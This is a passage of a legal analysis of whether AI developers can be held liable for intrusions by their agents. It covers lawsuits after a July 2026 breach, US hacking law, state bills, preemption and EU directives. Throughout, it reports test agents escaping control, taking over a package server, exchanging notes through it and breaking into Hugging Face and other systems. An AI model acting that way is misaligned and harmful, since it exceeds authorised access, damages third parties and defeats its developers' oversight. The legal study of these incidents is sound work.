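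A legal duty to report intrusions would give developers a reason to report only if the penalty for hiding them were large enough. If the developer in the example had a one in five chance of being found out, the penalty under strict liability would have to exceed $40 million, on top of the damages, for reporting the intrusion to cost less than hiding it. Under negligence, a penalty of a little over $20 million would be enough.

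## How courts and legislatures could make the designation

As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have sued an AI developer for carrying on an abnormally dangerous activity, and no court appears to have ruled on whether AI development is one. The lawsuits that followed the July breach rely mainly on consumer protection law and public nuisance. A nonprofit and state officials brought them, not the companies whose systems the agents entered.

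### Lawsuits and investigations after the July breach

| Action | Main legal theory | What it could produce | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's suit against OpenAI, September 29 | Unfair competition, resting on California's computer crime statute | An injunction, but no damages | No ruling |
| California's suit against OpenAI, November 16 | Unfair competition and public nuisance | An injunction, surrender of profits, civil penalties | No ruling |
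| Florida's motion against OpenAI, September 28 | Unfair and deceptive practices, within a wider suit | A temporary ban on developing new models without outside approval | No ruling reported by late October |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation, public from September 30 | Harm to consumers | Possible enforcement action | Open |

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim against OpenAI but indicated that it would not take legal action, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). In September, Hugging Face agreed to be acquired by the chipmaker Nvidia. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) then sued OpenAI.

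California's Unfair Competition Law lets LASST sue over a business practice that breaks another law, in this case the state's computer crime statute, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer, or causing access to it, without permission. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST also cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January, which stops a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7 after finding that agents had taken over its package server, but it did not learn of the attack on Hugging Face until July 20.

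LASST must also show that it suffered an injury of its own, since OpenAI's agents never attacked it. It points to dozens of hours that its staff diverted from other projects to brief regulators and the public. California's highest court accepted a similar injury in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' group had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. Federal courts can be stricter. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), as summarized by Midpage, a judge ruled against Tamlyn Hunt, an AI safety advocate who wanted OpenAI's products kept out of Hawaii until the company adopted certain safety measures. The judge held that expertise in AI safety did not give Hunt a personal stake in the case, though she allowed Hunt to amend most of the claims.

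California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not have that problem, because he sues on behalf of the public. He says in his complaint that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). He wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. It would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, and $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered. The penalties would not reimburse Hugging Face for its clean-up.

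Bonta calls the breach the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If he proves this carelessness, the breach becomes weaker evidence for strict liability, because better practices would have prevented it. OpenAI's spokesman complained that the suit singles out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026)). If careful companies all have the same problem, OpenAI looks less careless, but a plaintiff has better evidence that the danger remains despite care.

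Florida's case began on June 1, before the breach, and is mainly about ChatGPT's effects on its users. The negligence count in the Florida Attorney General's complaint concerns how OpenAI designed, tested and sold ChatGPT. The September motion adds the Hugging Face attack and other intrusions as reasons for an immediate order. It also quotes Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, as saying that the company was not on track to reduce to an acceptable level the risk of losing control of its models. A plaintiff seeking strict liability could use the same statement as evidence of residual risk.

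Florida wants a judge to stop OpenAI from developing models until an independent third party approves the company's safeguards, which is much more than strict liability would give the state. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*, such an order probably would not bind OpenAI outside Florida, because the statute behind the motion provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state".

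Several suits against OpenAI plead strict liability under the separate rule for defective products. The *Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a wrongful death case in San Francisco, has two such counts, for design defect and failure to warn. Florida's complaint also includes both theories. Under the product rule, a plaintiff must prove that the product was defective, but not that the defendant was careless. A win for these plaintiffs would help establish that software can be a defective product, but it would not decide whether hacking tests are abnormally dangerous.

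### How a plaintiff could put the question to a court

The best test case would involve physical damage, because the Restatements limit strict liability to that kind of harm. If a developer's AI agent wrecked a factory's pumps during a test, the owner could sue for negligence and add a claim for abnormally dangerous activity at almost no extra cost. The developer would ask the judge to dismiss the second claim before trial. The judge, who usually decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, could dismiss the claim at once or wait for evidence about how much risk remains when developers take care.

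If the owner sued in federal court, the judge would have to apply state law and might find no state precedent. Judge Posner predicted how Illinois's highest court would rule on the acrylonitrile spill. The federal judge in the belt-buckle pistol case instead sent the question to the Oregon Supreme Court, whose answer bound every trial court in Oregon. Asking the state's highest court would suit an AI case better, because state judges are free to disagree with a federal court's prediction.

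Each state would have to decide for itself whether to make the designation, but a developer could not avoid one by moving its laboratory. In accident cases, American courts usually start from the law of the place where the injury happened. A developer in California whose agent damages machinery in Washington could therefore face Washington's rule. The place of injury is harder to identify when the agent damages a cloud server, because the owner, the server and the people who rely on it may be in different states.

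California's public nuisance claim offers another route. Under the Second Restatement, someone who unintentionally interferes with a public right can be liable for a nuisance if the conduct was negligent or reckless, or if the activity was abnormally dangerous. Bonta could therefore argue, as a fallback, that OpenAI created a nuisance even if it was careful. But a public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the July breach directly affected only a few organizations, so he would have to rely on the wider danger from repeated intrusions.

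OpenAI has already answered a similar argument in the Hawaii case, where it said that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm that may result from the use of a lawful product", according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). That was a reasonable reply to Hunt, who had not alleged a concrete injury, but it is weaker against California, which can point to actual break-ins by models that OpenAI itself was testing.

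OpenAI also told the Hawaii court that judges should not balance competing interests across the whole of society. This objection has some force against an order banning a product from a state. If it applied to a designation, however, it would also rule out the comparison judges already make under factor (f) of section 520, between an activity's dangers and its value to the community. Judges have made that comparison for tunnels, fireworks and chemical shipments.

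Developers have a better objection, which is that a new judge-made rule could be unfair to them. A statute normally applies only to later conduct, but a court's ruling normally applies to the conduct in the case before it, even if the defendant could not have known the rule when it acted. A developer could therefore owe damages for tests it ran years earlier, when it had no reason to buy insurance against strict liability. The rule would surprise developers less now than in 2024, since the 2026 incidents made the danger public.

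### The federal hacking statute

On its face, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act offers Hugging Face a better remedy than tort law. It lets victims of some computer crimes sue for compensation, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. Its definition of loss includes the cost of responding to an attack, assessing the damage and restoring systems, which tort law often leaves out.

But the statute's hacking offenses require intent or knowledge, and OpenAI's staff did not intend their agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. A plaintiff would have a stronger case against a developer that watched its agents attack a real company and let them continue, because a court might infer that the developer intended the rest of the break-in. OpenAI's June alert is weaker evidence of intent, because it concerned a takeover of OpenAI's own package server.

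The statute also bars victims from suing under it for the negligent design or manufacture of software. A victim therefore could not avoid the problem of intent by alleging that the developer built its model carelessly. Congress could remove that exclusion, but the victim would then have an ordinary negligence claim and would face the usual difficulty of proving what a careful developer would have done.

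This leaves what Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, calls "victims without perpetrators". He told The New York Times, in an article republished by The Indian Express, that negligence could also be hard to prove when a model behaves harmfully for the first time, because the plaintiff has to show that the developer could have foreseen the harm. This difficulty applied to the first agents that used a package server to exchange notes, but it is much smaller for later ones because developers now know that agents can do this.

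After an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government system, one Australian official said that liability had to be traced to the intent of whoever created or directed the agent. Criminal punishment usually depends on intent, but requiring intent for compensation would leave most of the 2026 victims with nothing, because no person intended the break-ins.

### Bills that would make developers strictly liable

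A legislature could add the operation of certain AI systems to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, but the leading bills do not use the term "abnormally dangerous." Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358 and a similar bill in New York both rest on a comparison between a model and a human wrongdoer. Neither had become law by July 2026, when Weil described the principle behind them. Under both, the developer is liable only if neither the user nor any company that adapted the model was at fault.

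That condition makes sense for a business that buys an AI agent, but it could produce difficult trials. Suppose an agent hired to collect debts breaks into a bank. The developer would argue that the customer gave the agent reckless instructions, and the customer would argue that nobody could have predicted the break-in. The bank might have to prove that the customer was careful before it could recover from the developer. Legislators could help by making the developer prove that someone else was at fault. This problem hardly arises in the July breach, because OpenAI both built the research model and ran it.

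Comparing the model with a human also imports tort law's existing limits on which harms count. California courts have held that copying files without disrupting a computer is not a trespass to chattels, even when a human does it. If a state with that rule adopted Rhode Island's approach, a developer could argue that its agents had committed no tort by copying Hugging Face's data. Hugging Face's claim would then depend on whether the court also treated a violation of the hacking statutes as a tort. A bill meant to cover computer intrusions should therefore list unauthorized access among the wrongs it covers.

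Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a broader rule in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would treat building and running AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable as abnormally dangerous, with strict, joint and several liability. Developers could return to ordinary fault-based liability by qualifying for a safe harbor, for instance by building a system that is weak or narrow, or that does not act on its own.

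| Question | Rhode Island and New York bills | Aguirre's proposal | Designation by a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings the rule into play? | Conduct that would be a tort if a human did it | Harm from a highly autonomous, general and capable system | Harm from the risk that makes the activity dangerous |
| Who pays? | The developer, if users and adapters were not at fault | Those who built and ran the system, jointly | Whoever carried on the activity |
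| What takes a developer outside strict liability? | Fault by a user or adapter, or conduct that would not be a tort | A safe harbor | A finding that care removes the risk, or that the activity is common |
| Does it cover a clean-up without physical damage? | Only if tort law would make a human pay | Depends on how the statute defines harm | Probably not |

Some lawmakers use "safe harbor" to mean complete immunity. Under Aguirre's version, unlike under Dean Ball's private standards, a careless developer would still be liable.

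A safe harbor can depend on the kind of model a developer builds or on how the developer behaves. Aguirre's main harbors depend on the model, so they give developers a reason to build less dangerous ones. A harbor for developers that follow a written testing standard would give them a reason to adopt the standard but little reason to go beyond it. Courts can check the second kind more easily, provided that an independent party writes the standard and updates it often.

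The safe harbor for narrow systems needs an exception for offensive cyber capability. Otherwise, a company could train a model only to break into computers and argue that it was too narrow for strict liability. The exception could cover any system that can exploit weaknesses in other people's computers, even if it can do little else.

A legislature could also use a safe harbor to encourage disclosure. For example, it might protect a developer from punitive damages if it reported an intrusion to the victim within 72 hours of finding it. The victim would still recover its losses, and the developer would have less reason to hope that nobody traced the attack. The deadline should run from discovery because Anthropic took seven months to find its January incident. But a developer that failed to search its records should lose the protection.

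Legislatures can also address problems that a court would have to leave unresolved. They can count damaged data as property, set a minimum loss, require insurance, and delay the starting date so that companies can prepare. A court can decide the dispute before it and explain its reasons, but it cannot create an insurance program.

### Frontier AI laws and federal preemption

California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, but neither makes developers strictly liable for intrusions. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it leaves the attorney general to seek civil penalties. New York's RAISE Act also relies on state enforcement rather than lawsuits by victims. Victims can still bring ordinary tort claims, and a developer's published safety framework could help show what precautions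 the developer thought necessary.

These state laws might even make a designation harder to win, because a developer could argue that regulation has brought the danger under control. The Washington court accepted that argument about aircraft in *Crosby*, but the state laws mainly require developers to disclose their own plans and incidents.

A federal statute could displace all of this, because the Constitution makes valid federal statutes override conflicting state law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told his administration to work with Congress toward a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. An executive order cannot abolish a state's tort law by itself, and neither can the voluntary safety pledge that OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed at the White House in September 2026.

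Congress could expressly bar state tort claims, or it could regulate AI without mentioning them, which would leave courts to decide how much of state law survives. Tort claims can survive even in a field under close federal control. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that federal authority over nuclear safety did not bar an award of punitive damages under Oklahoma law for plutonium contamination. Companies that want one national rule for AI have a reason to ask Congress to bar state claims expressly.

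Some in Washington want less liability, but Senator Josh Hawley said at a September hearing that lawmakers might need to clarify that AI agents can be liable for consumer harms, as people and companies are. Making the agent itself liable would not help a victim, because an agent has no money. The developer or user would still have to be liable for what the agent did.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act already gives developers a federal defense against some state claims. It protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, and AI companies have invoked it in lawsuits over chatbots' conversations. It fits the July breach poorly because Hugging Face's complaint would be that OpenAI's agents ran commands on its servers, not that OpenAI published something a user had written.

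### Liability in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive comes closer to strict liability for software than any American statute, but it does so through product law. It expressly treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A claimant must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can presume that a product was defective if an obvious malfunction during ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage, or if the manufacturer failed to hand over relevant evidence. The first presumption resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, but goes further in that it relieves the claimant of proving the defect, while the doctrine only allows the claimant to argue the point to a jury.

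The directive would do little about a repeat of the July breach. Only individuals can claim under it, and a manufacturer escapes liability if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. A research model that a developer tests only in its own American laboratory would therefore probably fall outside the directive. Someone who gives away open-source software outside any commercial activity is also exempt, which could protect a hobbyist who publishes a hacking agent.

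Manufacturers have a further defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states can restrict it. A blaster does not have this defense, because liability for blasting does not depend on a defect. The defense would be most useful to a developer whose model caused harm in an entirely new way. A developer could hardly use it in 2027 for an agent that escaped through a shared package server, because that method had been publicly reported the year before.

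The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which covered claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. Businesses as well as individuals could have used it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. If an AI agent wipes a European company's servers, the company must therefore rely on national tort law, which varies by member state.
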